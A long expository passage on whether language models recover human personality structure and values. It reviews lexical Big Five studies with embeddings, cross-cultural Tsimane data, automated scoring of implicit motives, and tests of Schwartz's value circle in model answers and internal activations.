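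Later researchers picked a few hundred adjectives, asked people to rate themselves or someone they knew on each, and looked for correlations between the ratings. People rated as kind are usually rated high on "generous" and low on "cruel", which suggests a single dimension behind all three words. In English, this work produced the Big Five: Agreeableness, Extraversion, Conscientiousness, Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and become upset) and Openness (curiosity and imagination, which some researchers call Intellect).

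Ratings are slow to collect. The largest set of adjectives, with 1,710 terms, had only about 300 raters, all of them American or Australian undergraduates. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, replaced the raters with a language model. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took 435 familiar adjectives for which they also had 899 sets of ratings from the 1990s, 507 by people describing themselves and 392 by people describing someone else.
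2. They put each adjective into the same sentence, which began "Those close to me say I have a" and continued with two blanks, the word "and", the adjective and "personality". The model, DeBERTa, had learned to fill such blanks from Wikipedia, books and web pages.
3. For each blank, the model computes a list of 1,024 numbers that represents which words would fit there. Cutler and Condon averaged the two lists. Adjectives that keep similar company get similar lists: "gentle" would fit well in front of "and kind", and badly in front of "and cruel".
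4. They correlated the lists for all 94,395 pairs of adjectives and ran the same analysis on these correlations as on the human ratings.

The analysis finds the one dimension that accounts for as much of the pattern as possible, then a second that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Each adjective gets a loading on each dimension, a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly it belongs there and at which end. "Amiable" has a loading of 0.83 on the model's first dimension and 0.04 on its second. To compare a dimension from the ratings with one from the model, Cutler and Condon used a congruence coefficient,

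$$\phi=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2\;\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

where *xᵢ* is the loading of adjective *i* in the ratings and *yᵢ* its loading in the model. A value of 1 means that the two sets of loadings have the same pattern.

The first three dimensions had congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. The first, defined by words such as "amiable", "sincere" and "generous", resembles Agreeableness. The second runs from "impetuous" and "excitable" to "sedate" and "reserved" and roughly matches Extraversion. The third, which runs from "exacting" and "strict" to "lax" and "gullible", roughly matches Conscientiousness. Cutler and Condon adopt a guideline that only values above 0.85 show fair similarity, so the second and third are only loose resemblances.

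Neuroticism and Openness hardly appeared. The model's fourth dimension mixed them, grouping "emotional" and "melancholic" with "philosophical". The fifth had only seven adjectives of its own. Cutler and Condon repeated the analysis with 17 other models, and none had a separate dimension for either trait.

The first three dimensions were fairly robust. They appeared in sets of 83 to almost 18,000 adjectives, and in seven of eight sentences, including one about in-laws and one about an arch enemy. Combining the eight sentences raised the congruences slightly, to 0.93, 0.83 and 0.81. The choice of model mattered more, since one trained on electronic health records and one built to detect abusive comments matched the others only on the first dimension. These checks matter because Cutler and Condon had tried numerous models and sentences before choosing the ones they report.

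One of their summary figures is too high. They write that about 96% of the statistically significant correlations in the ratings have the same sign in the model. But they calculated the roughly 4% of exceptions as a share of all pairs, significant or not, so the rate of disagreement among the significant pairs must be higher.

Finding three dimensions suggests that most of the structure came from the ordinary use of the words. The training text also contained a great deal of writing about the Big Five, but a model that had absorbed the structure from that theory would probably have five dimensions.

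### Words for people, and people

The model's dimensions describe how adjectives relate to one another, and applying them to people requires a further assumption. "Kind" and "generous" would be close in meaning even in a town where kind people were stingy. In the 1970s Shweder and the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade argued that ratings of people have the same defect, because they largely reflect how raters classify words, regardless of what the rated person is like.

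Cutler and Condon's results fit that criticism closely. The ratings showed a similar pattern to the text, but a much fainter one, with an average correlation (ignoring sign) of about 0.09, compared with 0.25 in the model. They conclude that most of what raters share is semantic. They still reject the sceptical reading, because the lexical hypothesis says that the vocabulary and the traits have the same structure, and they think the noise in the ratings probably comes from real differences between individuals. The model has recovered the structure of English talk about people. If the lexical hypothesis is true, it has also recovered the structure of personality.

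Neuroticism and Openness may be faint because they are harder for other people to see. Colleagues soon notice whether someone helps them, talks over them or misses deadlines, and they have reason to discuss it. They might not notice for years that he lies awake worrying, so they have less need of a word for it. Studies in other languages have a similar gap. In Italy, researchers found a Neuroticism factor when they used translated questionnaires but not when they started from Italian words, according to the review in Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013), *How Universal Is the Big Five?*. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, the leading advocates of five universal traits, concluded that not every trait has adjectives to describe it.

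Visibility can't be the whole explanation. The main sentence was about what "those close to me" say, which favours traits that others can see, but the last two dimensions were no more stable when the sentence began "I tend to be". People also often write about distress, but they may do so in whole sentences ("I lay awake again") and in words for passing moods, which a study of trait adjectives would miss. The two traits are also weaker in the human ratings, where the fourth and fifth dimensions account for 13% and 10% of what all five explain before rotation, a standard statistical adjustment that spreads the total more evenly.

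### A second study finds no traits

Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They converted each of 2,818 trait adjectives into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and grouped the embeddings using K-means. This procedure places a chosen number of centres among the words, assigns each word to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.

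None of the six groups they chose looked like a personality trait. The most cohesive contained "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent", "unintelligent" and "unlikable", which share a negative prefix as much as anything psychological. The groups were also of little use for describing online discussions, because in most of the Reddit communities they examined, a single group accounted for over 83% of the trait adjectives. A version of the Big Five built from 50 standard adjectives did better, showing, for instance, that words related to Neuroticism were most common in a forum about marriage. When Bouguettaya and Stuart sorted the 300 statements of a personality questionnaire into five groups, four matched Big Five traits, but none matched Extraversion.

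The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they look for different kinds of structure. Bouguettaya and Stuart used k-means, which assigns each word to exactly one group and does not represent opposites. They report similar results from other clustering methods, but those also look for groups rather than dimensions. In Cutler and Condon's analysis, "excitable" and "sedate" are the two ends of one dimension, and a word like "stern" can load on several dimensions at once. Bouguettaya and Stuart also embedded their adjectives without a surrounding sentence to show that "cold" describes a person.

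The two studies disagree about Extraversion, which Cutler and Condon recovered moderately well, and about the lexical hypothesis itself, which Bouguettaya and Stuart think their results undermine. I find Cutler and Condon more convincing on the lexical hypothesis because they compared their dimensions with ratings of people, and Bouguettaya and Stuart did not. Bouguettaya and Stuart's own measure of how well each scheme fits the questionnaire gives nearly the same score to the Big Five (0.312) and their six groups (0.308). Together, the studies show that the same vocabulary can yield quite different structures depending on how they are extracted, so we need the ratings to judge which structure to believe.

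### The Tsimane

The ratings that Cutler and Condon used came from well-educated English speakers, so agreement with them is not evidence about other societies. Gurven and colleagues tested the Big Five among the Tsimane, who also judged the seven stories of wrongdoing for Fessler and colleagues. The Tsimane live in the Bolivian lowlands, where they grow plantains, rice and manioc, and also fish and hunt. About a quarter of adults can read. In one sample, 632 people answered a standard 44-item questionnaire in their own language, and in a separate sample 430 people described their husbands or wives.

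The five factors did not appear. Answers to questions meant to measure the same trait often did not correlate, and the spouses' descriptions fitted the expected pattern no better. Gurven and colleagues instead found two main dimensions, which they call prosociality and industriousness. When they removed reverse-worded questions, which can confuse people unused to questionnaires, they found factors resembling Extraversion, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, but the five-factor model still fitted badly.

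Translation could explain why the Big Five fit the Tsimane poorly. Their language has no word for "art" or "enthusiasm", and "radiates enthusiasm" was translated as a phrase meaning roughly "you really show to others whatever it is you want". Such tests also work less well in poorer countries. A study of 19 countries, cited in *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia*, found that a short Big Five test was more reliable where national educational achievement was higher. But unfamiliarity with tests doesn't seem to be the main problem, because the model fitted no better among Tsimane who had been to school or spoke Spanish.

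The traits that are clearest in English text are roughly the ones that hold up best elsewhere. *Personality traits across countries* notes that some cross-cultural studies have replicated only three factors, which resemble Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Extraversion, and it matches the two Tsimane dimensions to the first two. Neuroticism again holds up less well. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that a comparison of 31 countries supported metric invariance for every Big Five trait except Neuroticism. An even simpler pattern may be more widespread. *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* reports a single general factor among the Tsimane, which some researchers interpret as social effectiveness. Gurven and colleagues mention that the Tsimane often describe one another simply as good or bad.

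In one small attempt to combine languages, Cutler and Condon gave a multilingual model their English adjectives along with Spanish translations. The first dimension only separated the English words from the Spanish ones, and the second resembled Agreeableness. Since the Spanish list was a machine translation of the English one, it could not have revealed a trait that only Spanish speakers name.

The Tsimane result is a problem for the view that the Big Five are part of human nature. It is less of a problem for Tooby and Cosmides, whose argument is about mechanisms that all people share. Even if people share the same mechanisms, which traits tend to occur together could depend on how they live. In a village where nearly everyone farms, fishes and looks after kin, a person may have little opportunity to be sociable but lazy, or inventive but cold.

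### Scoring a story for motives

The adjective studies suggest that words for people best record what others can observe. Motives are harder to observe, and people describe their own unreliably, as Brown's fasters probably would. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues studied motives without asking people to describe them. They showed people ambiguous pictures, asked for a short story about each, and scored the stories for three implicit motives, which are non-conscious needs that influence behaviour. Achievement is an interest in doing something better, affiliation an interest in making, keeping or repairing friendly relationships, and power an interest in impressing, influencing or controlling others. The modern version of the test is called the Picture Story Exercise.

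Suppose the picture shows two women in a laboratory, and someone writes:

> Marta has run the test nine times because she wants a cleaner result than anyone has had before. When her assistant breaks a flask and goes quiet, Marta takes her to lunch so they can be friends again.

A coder marks the first sentence for achievement, because Marta wants to surpass a standard, and the second for affiliation, because she wants to repair a relationship. Neither sentence gets a mark for power, but the second would have if Marta had instead made the assistant apologize in front of the laboratory. The coder adds up the marks over several stories, and researchers usually adjust the totals for length.

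The scoring depends on purposes, which Alfano and colleagues' word counts could not detect. A mention of lunch would earn no mark by itself. The coder also does not ask whether the writer personally wants clean results or friends. The method assumes that people who care a great deal about friendship will think of it more readily when a picture leaves them free to think of anything.

The scores correlate only weakly with the motives people report on questionnaires. A man may strongly agree with every questionnaire item about success and then write five stories about reconciliation. McClelland and colleagues proposed the distinction between implicit and explicit (self-reported) motives in 1989, and numerous studies have since treated them as two separate systems and used them to predict various outcomes (Schüler, Brandstätter and colleagues, 2015). In McClelland's view, implicit motives show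 in what people do spontaneously over long periods, and explicit motives show in their deliberate choices.

Stories that measured nothing would also correlate weakly with questionnaires, so the method needs evidence from outside the text. In some experiments, researchers arouse a motive and then check whether people's stories contain more signs of it. Other research, reviewed in *Improving the Assessment of Implicit Motives Using IRT* (Runge, Lang and colleagues, 2018), found that people in samples from European-American, Latin American and African cultures were more satisfied with their lives when their implicit and explicit motives for achievement and affiliation matched. If the story scores were noise, whether they matched the questionnaire should make no difference to people's satisfaction.

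A person's score on one picture poorly predicts their score on the next, although total scores are more stable when people retake the test. Runge and colleagues explain this by comparing motives to hunger, which subsides after a meal. In their account, motives compete for expression and each weakens for a while after it is expressed, so someone who has just written about two friends reconciling may write about ambition in the next story. A single text is therefore weak evidence about its author, even when it is scored perfectly.

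### Machine coders

Hand-scoring is so laborious that it has held the field back. Nilsson and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Implicit Motive Codings Are at Least as Accurate as Humans' and 99% Faster*, trained models on 85,028 sentences that experts had coded. The language model RoBERTa turned each sentence into an embedding, and a simple classifier learned to predict the experts' codes from the embeddings. In a second version, they also adjusted RoBERTa itself. They tested both versions on stories by 551 people whose writing was not used in training.

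The table gives intraclass correlations, which measure agreement, with 1 being perfect. The first column averages earlier studies in which human coders scored the same stories.

| Motive | Between human coders | Model and human coder | Same, with RoBERTa adjusted | Same, for single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Affiliation | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
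| Power | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The model agrees with human coders on a person's total score at least as well as coders have agreed with each other, though the comparison is rough because the figures for human coders come from other studies that used other stories. The supplement to Nilsson and colleagues' paper shows that agreement on single sentences is lower, since errors partly cancel when the model adds sentences together. When three new coders read sentences on which the model and the original experts had strongly disagreed, they sided with the model 85% of the time. The model also reproduced the results of two classic experiments that aroused a motive in participants, and this is better evidence that it measures motives than agreement with coders could be.

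Some disagreements come from the scoring rule. Two of the three new coders saw a power motive in a sentence about two presidential candidates in a "duel", while the model gave it a probability of 5%. An election can be about winning, which counts as achievement, or about ruling, which counts as power.

The model's performance also varies greatly between pictures. For achievement, one version of the model agreed with the experts at 0.86 on stories about a picture called "Applause", but at only 0.19 on stories about a couple by a river. Probably few people think of personal excellence when they see the couple, which leaves little for the model and the experts to agree on.

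The scoring rule does work across some changes of language and period. The researchers translated most of the stories from German into English before scoring them. A German language model did slightly worse on the originals. On 111 people's stories from 1949, the English model's agreement with the original coders on achievement was 0.87, as good as on recent stories. Other groups have built similar tools. In *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises*, Brede and colleagues report that theirs is comparable to experts in accuracy and supports several more languages. Ring (2026), in *Motivational Computing*, describes a model trained on more than 350,000 coded English sentences.

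### The same pictures in Cameroon, Costa Rica and Germany

A model can score a Cameroonian story exactly as an expert would and still be wrong about Cameroonians' motives. A picture of a ship's captain might make people in one country think of authority and people in another think of a fishing trip with friends. Their scores would then differ even if they wanted power equally. This is the problem of measurement invariance again, with pictures instead of questions.

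Hofer, Chasiotis and colleagues (2005), in *The Measurement of Implicit Motives in Three Cultures*, looked for pictures that could be used to measure the affiliation and power motives without cultural bias. They ran two pretests and a main study with students and non-students in Cameroon, Costa Rica and Germany. They checked whether the two motives meant the same thing in each country, whether the testing procedure affected people differently, and whether any picture drew more of a motive from one group than from others with the same overall level of that motive. They found sets of pictures without detectable bias for both motives.

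Runge and colleagues reached a similar result with another picture test and a more exact statistical model. They analysed stories by 369 adults: 125 in Cameroon (all from the Nso ethnic group), 124 in Germany and 120 in Costa Rica. Nine of the twelve pictures showed no bias. The other three showed some, but the researchers could keep them because their model can estimate a biased picture's effect separately for each country. Earlier work they cite found substantial differences between the countries, such as a gap of 0.88 standard deviations between Cameroon and Costa Rica in the need for achievement.

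The results fit the intermediate view best. People in three very different countries wrote about the same motives in ways that researchers could compare, as a universalist would have expected, but the motives differed in strength. However, the researchers looked only for motives already on their list, so they would have missed a motive peculiar to the Nso. The invariance also resulted partly from the study's design, since Hofer and colleagues set out to find pictures that would produce it.

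No one has selected the training text of a language model in this way, so in effect every writer has chosen their own picture. If one country's text contains many company reports and another's contains many wedding announcements, a motive scorer will find more achievement in the first and more affiliation in the second, even if the two populations have identical motives. To compare the populations, a researcher would have to hold the topic and type of writing constant, then check the scores against something people did. Without that check, a text, like any record of behaviour, is compatible with many different sets of motives.

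If a developer asks a model what people want, the answer will probably resemble people's explicit motives more than their implicit ones, because it draws on what writers have said about wanting. Signs of implicit motives are also in the training text, in what the characters in stories are trying to do, and a model that writes convincing stories must have learned some of them. But giving the model a picture and scoring its story would not show what the model itself is inclined to do, because the evidence connecting power imagery with a desire for power comes entirely from studies of people.

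## Schwartz's circle of values inside language models

Psychologists can score a story for achievement without considering affiliation, because they treat each motive separately. Schwartz, whose value names appeared in the invented societies A and B, theorizes that the main human values form a circle because some goals are easy to pursue together and others conflict. A language model could learn from almost any text that people want safety and excitement. To reproduce the circle, it must also learn that the people who most want excitement tend to care less about safety.

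### Ten values and their conflicts

Schwartz's original theory of 1992 has ten values. The table lists them in the order of the circle, so each value lies between the ones above and below it, and universalism is next to self-direction. The short definitions follow Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*

| Value | Goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
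| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change, bordering on self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success through competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status and control | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint under social norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Conservation |
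| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The order of the values around the circle reflects how easily people can pursue them together. A woman who leaves her family's law firm to become a diver gains independence and excitement, but breaks with custom and disappoints her relatives. Self-direction and stimulation are therefore neighbours, and both lie across the circle from conformity and tradition. A manager who wants to control his colleagues usually enjoys outdoing them too, but finds it hard to put their welfare first. Power is therefore next to achievement and across from benevolence and universalism. A later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values, separating, for example, power over people from power through wealth.

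The main human data come from a questionnaire with 57 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to have a good time. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a scale from 1 to 6. Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch analysed the answers of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) report in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* that the values in these data form a circle in the predicted order. Researchers have tested Schwartz's theory in nearly 100 countries.

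Priorities differ much more. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey, into scores on the ten values, and sorted the people into five types. The largest type, 37% of people, scores high on stimulation and self-direction. Another type, 14% of people, scores high on power and near zero on stimulation. Countries differ mainly in how many people of each type they contain. Still, the average ranking in most societies has caring for close others near the top and dominating others near the bottom. Schwartz's findings therefore suggest that people share part of the ranking as well as the structure, which is a little more than the intermediate view requires.

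A particularist could object that the questionnaire helped produce the agreement. Schwartz and his colleagues have refined it since the 1980s, and researchers who refine a questionnaire drop statements that give unexpected results. A value that only one society holds would be easy to miss this way, as it would be with the pictures that Hofer and colleagues selected.

### How to test for a circle

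The first of the test's four steps is to subtract each respondent's average rating from each of their ratings. For example, if one person rates benevolence 6, self-direction 5, conformity 5 and power 4, and another rates them 4, 3, 3 and 2, their averages are 5 and 3, and both end up with scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1. They have the same priorities, but the first person rates everything higher.

The second step is to correlate the adjusted scores across respondents. These correlations are made up:

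| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Power | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Self-direction | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Power | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Conformity | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The third step, multidimensional scaling, turns the correlations into a map that places more strongly correlated values closer together. One way is to convert each correlation *r* into a distance, $d=\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. Benevolence and power are then 1.90 apart, benevolence and conformity 1.55, and benevolence and self-direction 1.41. These distances do not fit exactly on a flat surface, so the standard solution approximates them with a rectangle. Benevolence and power are at opposite corners, and self-direction and conformity are at the other two. The diagonals are 1.90 long and the sides are 1.41 and 1.26.

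The fourth step compares this map with the theory, which puts the four values at the corners of a square. Scaling fixes only the distances, so the map may come out turned or mirrored. Procrustes rotation turns, reflects and resizes it until it lies as close to the theoretical map as possible, and then measures what is left over:

$$D=\min_{s,R}\sum_i\lVert t_i-sRm_i\rVert^2$$

Here *mᵢ* is the position of value *i* on the map, *tᵢ* is its position in the theory, *R* is a rotation or reflection, and *s* is a change of size. If both maps are first centred and scaled so that each map's squared distances from the centre add up to 1, the misfit *D* runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no resemblance. The rectangle has a misfit of 0.003, which would rise to 0.72 if power and conformity changed places in the table of correlations.

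Four values are too few for a serious test, because they can be arranged in a circle in only three ways, and a random order would pass one time in three. Ten values have 181,440 possible orders. It also matters which pairs of values correlate negatively, because subtracting each respondent's average score forces some negative correlations to appear whether or not the values form a circle. Anyone above their own average on one value must be below it on another.

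### Invented respondents

Rozen and colleagues gave the 57 descriptions to six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and versions of Llama and Gemma. The test needs respondents who differ, so the researchers collected 300 sets of answers for each of five kinds of prompt. They did this at two levels of randomness in the models' word choice. They then compared each map with the map from Schwartz and Cieciuch's human data.

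| Prompt | Whom the model had to answer as | Misfit to the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nobody in particular | 0.42–0.92 |
| Name | Someone with a given title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Demographic | Someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Persona | A character the model had described in two or three sentences | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | Someone with one stated value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" | 0.10–0.23 |

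The poor fit of the basic prompt is weak evidence against the circle. When the same assistant answers the same questions 300 times, its answers differ mostly by chance, and there is no reason to expect chance differences to form a circle. One Gemma model's answers did not vary at all on some values.

The value anchor worked because a single value in the prompt shaped the models' scores for all the others. The models scored that value highest, its neighbours slightly lower, and values on the far side of the circle lowest. In five of the six models, the scores closely followed a sine wave. For example, a model told only that someone obeys all rules also gave that person high scores for safety and custom and a low score for thrill-seeking. This pattern is a fairly detailed recovery of human values at the level of description.

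However, the anchors came from another of Schwartz's questionnaires, so Rozen and colleagues had in effect created a population whose members differed in exactly the ways the theory describes. The demographic prompt is a harder test because it gives a person's age, job and hobby without naming a value. Its results ranged from nearly as good as the anchored ones, for the larger Gemma model, to very poor, for Gemini Pro. The average ranking of values depended less on the prompt. In many combinations of model and prompt, it correlated above 0.8 with the human ranking, with benevolence high and power low, although GPT-4 with the basic prompt was an exception.

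### Directions in a model's internal numbers

Researchers look for recovery in structure by examining a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while it reads and writes. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) took 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots and had models answer them twice, once without special instructions and once with an instruction to prioritize a given value. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify which answers expressed the value, then calculated a direction for that value as the difference between the average activations for answers that expressed it and for answers that did not.

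Each value thus had two directions, one from the uninstructed answers and one from the instructed ones. Han and colleagues split each pair into a shared axis, for what the two have in common, and a difference axis. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ten shared axes lay unusually close to a flat plane: two dimensions explained 72.5% of their variance, compared with little more than 20% for ten unrelated directions. A Procrustes comparison with the theoretical circle, which also tests the order of the values, gave an *R²* of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four broad groups. The match for the ten separate values was weaker, but better than chance. The difference axes showed no circle, which suggests that the structure does not come from the model's response to being told what to value.

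These directions also affect what a model writes. When Han and colleagues added a value's direction to the activations, the model's score for that value on Schwartz's questionnaire rose by an average of 1.7 points on the six-point scale with the uninstructed directions, and by 2.2 with the instructed ones. The averages cover English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean versions of the questionnaire, although all the directions came from English text. So the model uses much the same representation of a value in all five languages. This does not show that speakers of those languages hold the same values, because the model may be interpreting Korean sentences, for example, using associations it learned from English.

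Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether the circle appears before post-training. They collected about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one neutral answer, and extracted directions for 20 values. In theory, two values that are *k* steps apart on a circle of 20 should have a similarity of

$$T=\cos(18^\circ\times k)$$

which is close to 1 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. With the best method, the similarities in a base model had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the theoretical ones. In the post-trained version of the same model, the correlation was 0.33. It was lower after post-training for every method they tried. The circle therefore forms in pretraining, as the directions for moral foundations did, and assistant training blurs it.

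A correlation of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The tiny *p*-value that Abootorabi and colleagues report for it overstates the evidence, because the 190 pairs of values come from only 20 directions and so are not independent.

Whether the circle appears depends even more on the method than on the stage of training. The methods that found it average over many contrasting texts. Other methods search for any change that makes the model give the desired answers. These other methods steer the model about equally well, but their directions showed almost no trace of the circle, with rank correlations of at most 0.12. So researchers can make a model express benevolence through a direction that has no particular relation to its directions for universalism or power. The circle describes how text about values differs on average, and a model's behaviour need not depend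 on it.

Methods that preserved the circle did have more orderly side effects. When Abootorabi and colleagues used them to strengthen one value, compatible values rose and opposing ones fell. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar pattern based only on models' behaviour. When researchers shifted one value, the values most involved in the change were concentrated in connected stretches of the circle.

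### What the wording alone can produce

A circle in a model's answers might reflect only the meanings of the statements it rates. If two statements mean nearly the same thing, a model will rate them alike whatever persona it is given. Shweder and D'Andrade raised the same objection to personality ratings in the 1970s.

In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the human value structure can be recovered from the meaning of the survey statements alone, without respondents, real or invented. They converted each of the 57 statements into an embedding and subtracted the average of all 57. Each number in the embedding takes the place of a respondent, so this step is equivalent to removing a respondent's average rating. They then correlated the 19 values with one another. Across the 171 pairs,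 these correlations correlated at 0.74 with those from the 49 countries, so the embeddings account for 55% of the variance in the human data. After Procrustes rotation, the two dimensions of the map had congruences of 0.88 and 0.82 with the human map. The first meets the guideline that Cutler and Condon used for adjectives, and the second falls just short.

This weakens any conclusion drawn from a questionnaire-based circle, since the questionnaire already contains most of the circle. But the circle could come from the meanings of words and still reflect people's values, because an embedding reflects how people use words, including which goals they praise together and which they set against each other. Dictionaries don't define "custom" as the opposite of "adventure", so if the two are far apart in an embedding, part of the reason may be that people who write fondly of one tend to complain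 about the other. In that case the model has learned about people through their words, as the lexical hypothesis would predict for traits.

A better test would use values for which similarity in meaning differs from similarity in people's answers. In Pellert and colleagues' map, stimulation is closer to hedonism than it is in the human data, presumably because people describe excitement and pleasure in similar terms. A researcher could give a model personas that mention no values and check where stimulation falls. If its position matched the human data, the model would have learned something it could not have got from the wording of the statements.

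Models also confuse neighbouring values when they label texts. Chetvergov and colleagues had 20 models pick the main value expressed in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. The models chose correctly 68.3% of the time. When they were wrong, they picked a neighbour of the right value in 50.9% of cases, compared with the 24.4% expected from their general preferences for certain labels. They confused stimulation and hedonism in both directions, but other errors went mainly one way. For example, they labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism.

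Some of this vagueness is in the texts, since two human readers chose the same value for only 62.4% of them. The vagueness still affects the studies of internal directions, because Han and colleagues relied on a model to decide which answers expressed which value. If that model often mistakes universalism for benevolence, the two sets of answers will overlap, and the two directions will be close partly because of that overlap.

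Using conversations as data avoids the questionnaire's wording but not the labelling problem. *Value Faces* (2026) describes a system that rated the values people showed in their own conversations. The correlation between two values fell steadily with their distance around the circle, from 0.26 for neighbours to −0.17 for opposites. Both correlations are weak, so many conversations must show opposing values together or neighbouring values apart. An assistant that inferred a user's whole outlook from one remark about tradition would therefore often be wrong.

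### Schwartz's theory in the training text

The models' training text also includes writing about Schwartz's theory. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing of language models, defines data contamination as a model's exposure to test items during training, which can lead it to reproduce memorized patterns.

Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire may have been in their models' training text. They doubt that it matters much, because they gave the models no information about what they were trying to reconstruct, and because their best model is of moderate size. Neither reason is strong. Training can affect the result even if the model is given no information about the test's purpose. If thousands of web pages list achievement next to power, pretraining will tend to move their embeddings closer together, regardless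 of the prompt used later.

Some results count against the idea that models merely repeat the theory. An assistant can presumably describe Schwartz's circle at least as well as its base model can, yet Abootorabi and colleagues found a weaker circle in the assistant. Chetvergov and colleagues' models recognized fewer than half of the texts about universalism, even though they were given the names of the ten values. Rozen and colleagues got their worst circles from the basic prompt, which used the well-known questionnaire with its usual instructions. But a model might have memorized the circle and use it only when a prompt mentions a value, which would also explain why the value anchor did best.

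Several controls would help to settle the matter. *Beyond Independent Labels*, a 2026 study of software that detects values in text, builds knowledge of the circle into the software and compares it with a circle in which the 19 values are in random order. This comparison can show whether Schwartz's particular order matters or whether any circle would work as well. Abootorabi and colleagues reworded all their questions and answers and extracted the directions again to check whether the directions depended on particular phrases. Neither control removes the theory from the model's training. To do that, researchers would have to train two copies of a small model, one with and one without every document that mentions Schwartz, or use a model trained only on text from before 1992.

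Comparing countries would be easier. The published circle is the same for everyone, but the human data behind it come from 49 groups, and each group's map will differ from the ideal circle in its own way. Pellert and colleagues suggest measuring how close a model's map is to each country's. If a model answering as people from one country reproduced that country's differences, it would be very unlikely to have copied them from a textbook drawing.

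This comparison would also give better evidence about whether the circle is universal. So far, researchers have mostly compared models with the average of all the groups or with the theoretical circle. If a model trained largely on English text matches a pooled human map, that shows that English text contains the circle. The evidence that people elsewhere share it comes from their questionnaire answers.

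### Models answering for themselves

All these tests start from Schwartz's list. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead applied the lexical approach to text that models had written. One model extracted statements that express a value, another named the values behind them, and the researchers removed near-duplicates. They then measured these values in the writing of 33 models, each with 21 prompts, and treated each of the 693 combinations as a respondent.

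The analysis gave five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. The first four look much like Schwartz's self-transcendence, openness to change, conservation and self-enhancement, in that order. The match is less independent than it seems, because the 21 prompts were value anchors like those of Rozen and colleagues, and will have spread the respondents out along Schwartz's lines. Rationality has no obvious place on the circle. It might be peculiar to assistants, which developers train to reason carefully. It might also be a value of written argument in general, because researchers who label human arguments have added a category for objectivity to Schwartz's 19 values. Ye and colleagues studied only post-trained models, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

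In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to prioritize moral statements, so that assistants could not approve of everything. Thirty-five people living in 22 countries sorted 140 statements into nine columns by priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, with only eight in the highest. Twelve models each ranked the same statements 20 times, and the researchers divided each ranking into the same nine columns.

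The people's sorts fell into three broad viewpoints, which Zheng and colleagues call empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (8) and liberty and accountability (5). How closely the models matched this structure varied with the model family and the wording of the prompt, and a model could match well overall but poorly in part of the circle. Some models gave nearly the same ranking every time, which left too little variation to analyse.

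The human structure in this study reflects how people differ from one another, while each model's structure reflects small differences between repeated runs of one model under the same instructions. Those differences are closer to one person's wavering than to a disagreement between 35 people, so a low match may mean only that the model has a single viewpoint. The sorting task is more useful for comparing priorities, because everyone must use the same columns, which removes differences in how generously they give marks.

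Zhang and colleagues compared priorities on a much larger scale. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on the same ten values as the survey respondents. They describe each model or country by its average position (*μ*) and by a matrix of how its answers spread and correlate (*Σ*), and measure the distance between two of them as

$$W_2^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

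The formula separates the two kinds of difference examined in this research. The first term measures differences in priorities, and the second measures differences in structure, along with differences in spread.

The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484. Most models were further than that from even their closest country, and about 91.9% of the gap came from the first term. Eleven of the 21 representative models also had less spread than any national group. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low spread to alignment training, which aims to make assistants stable and controllable.

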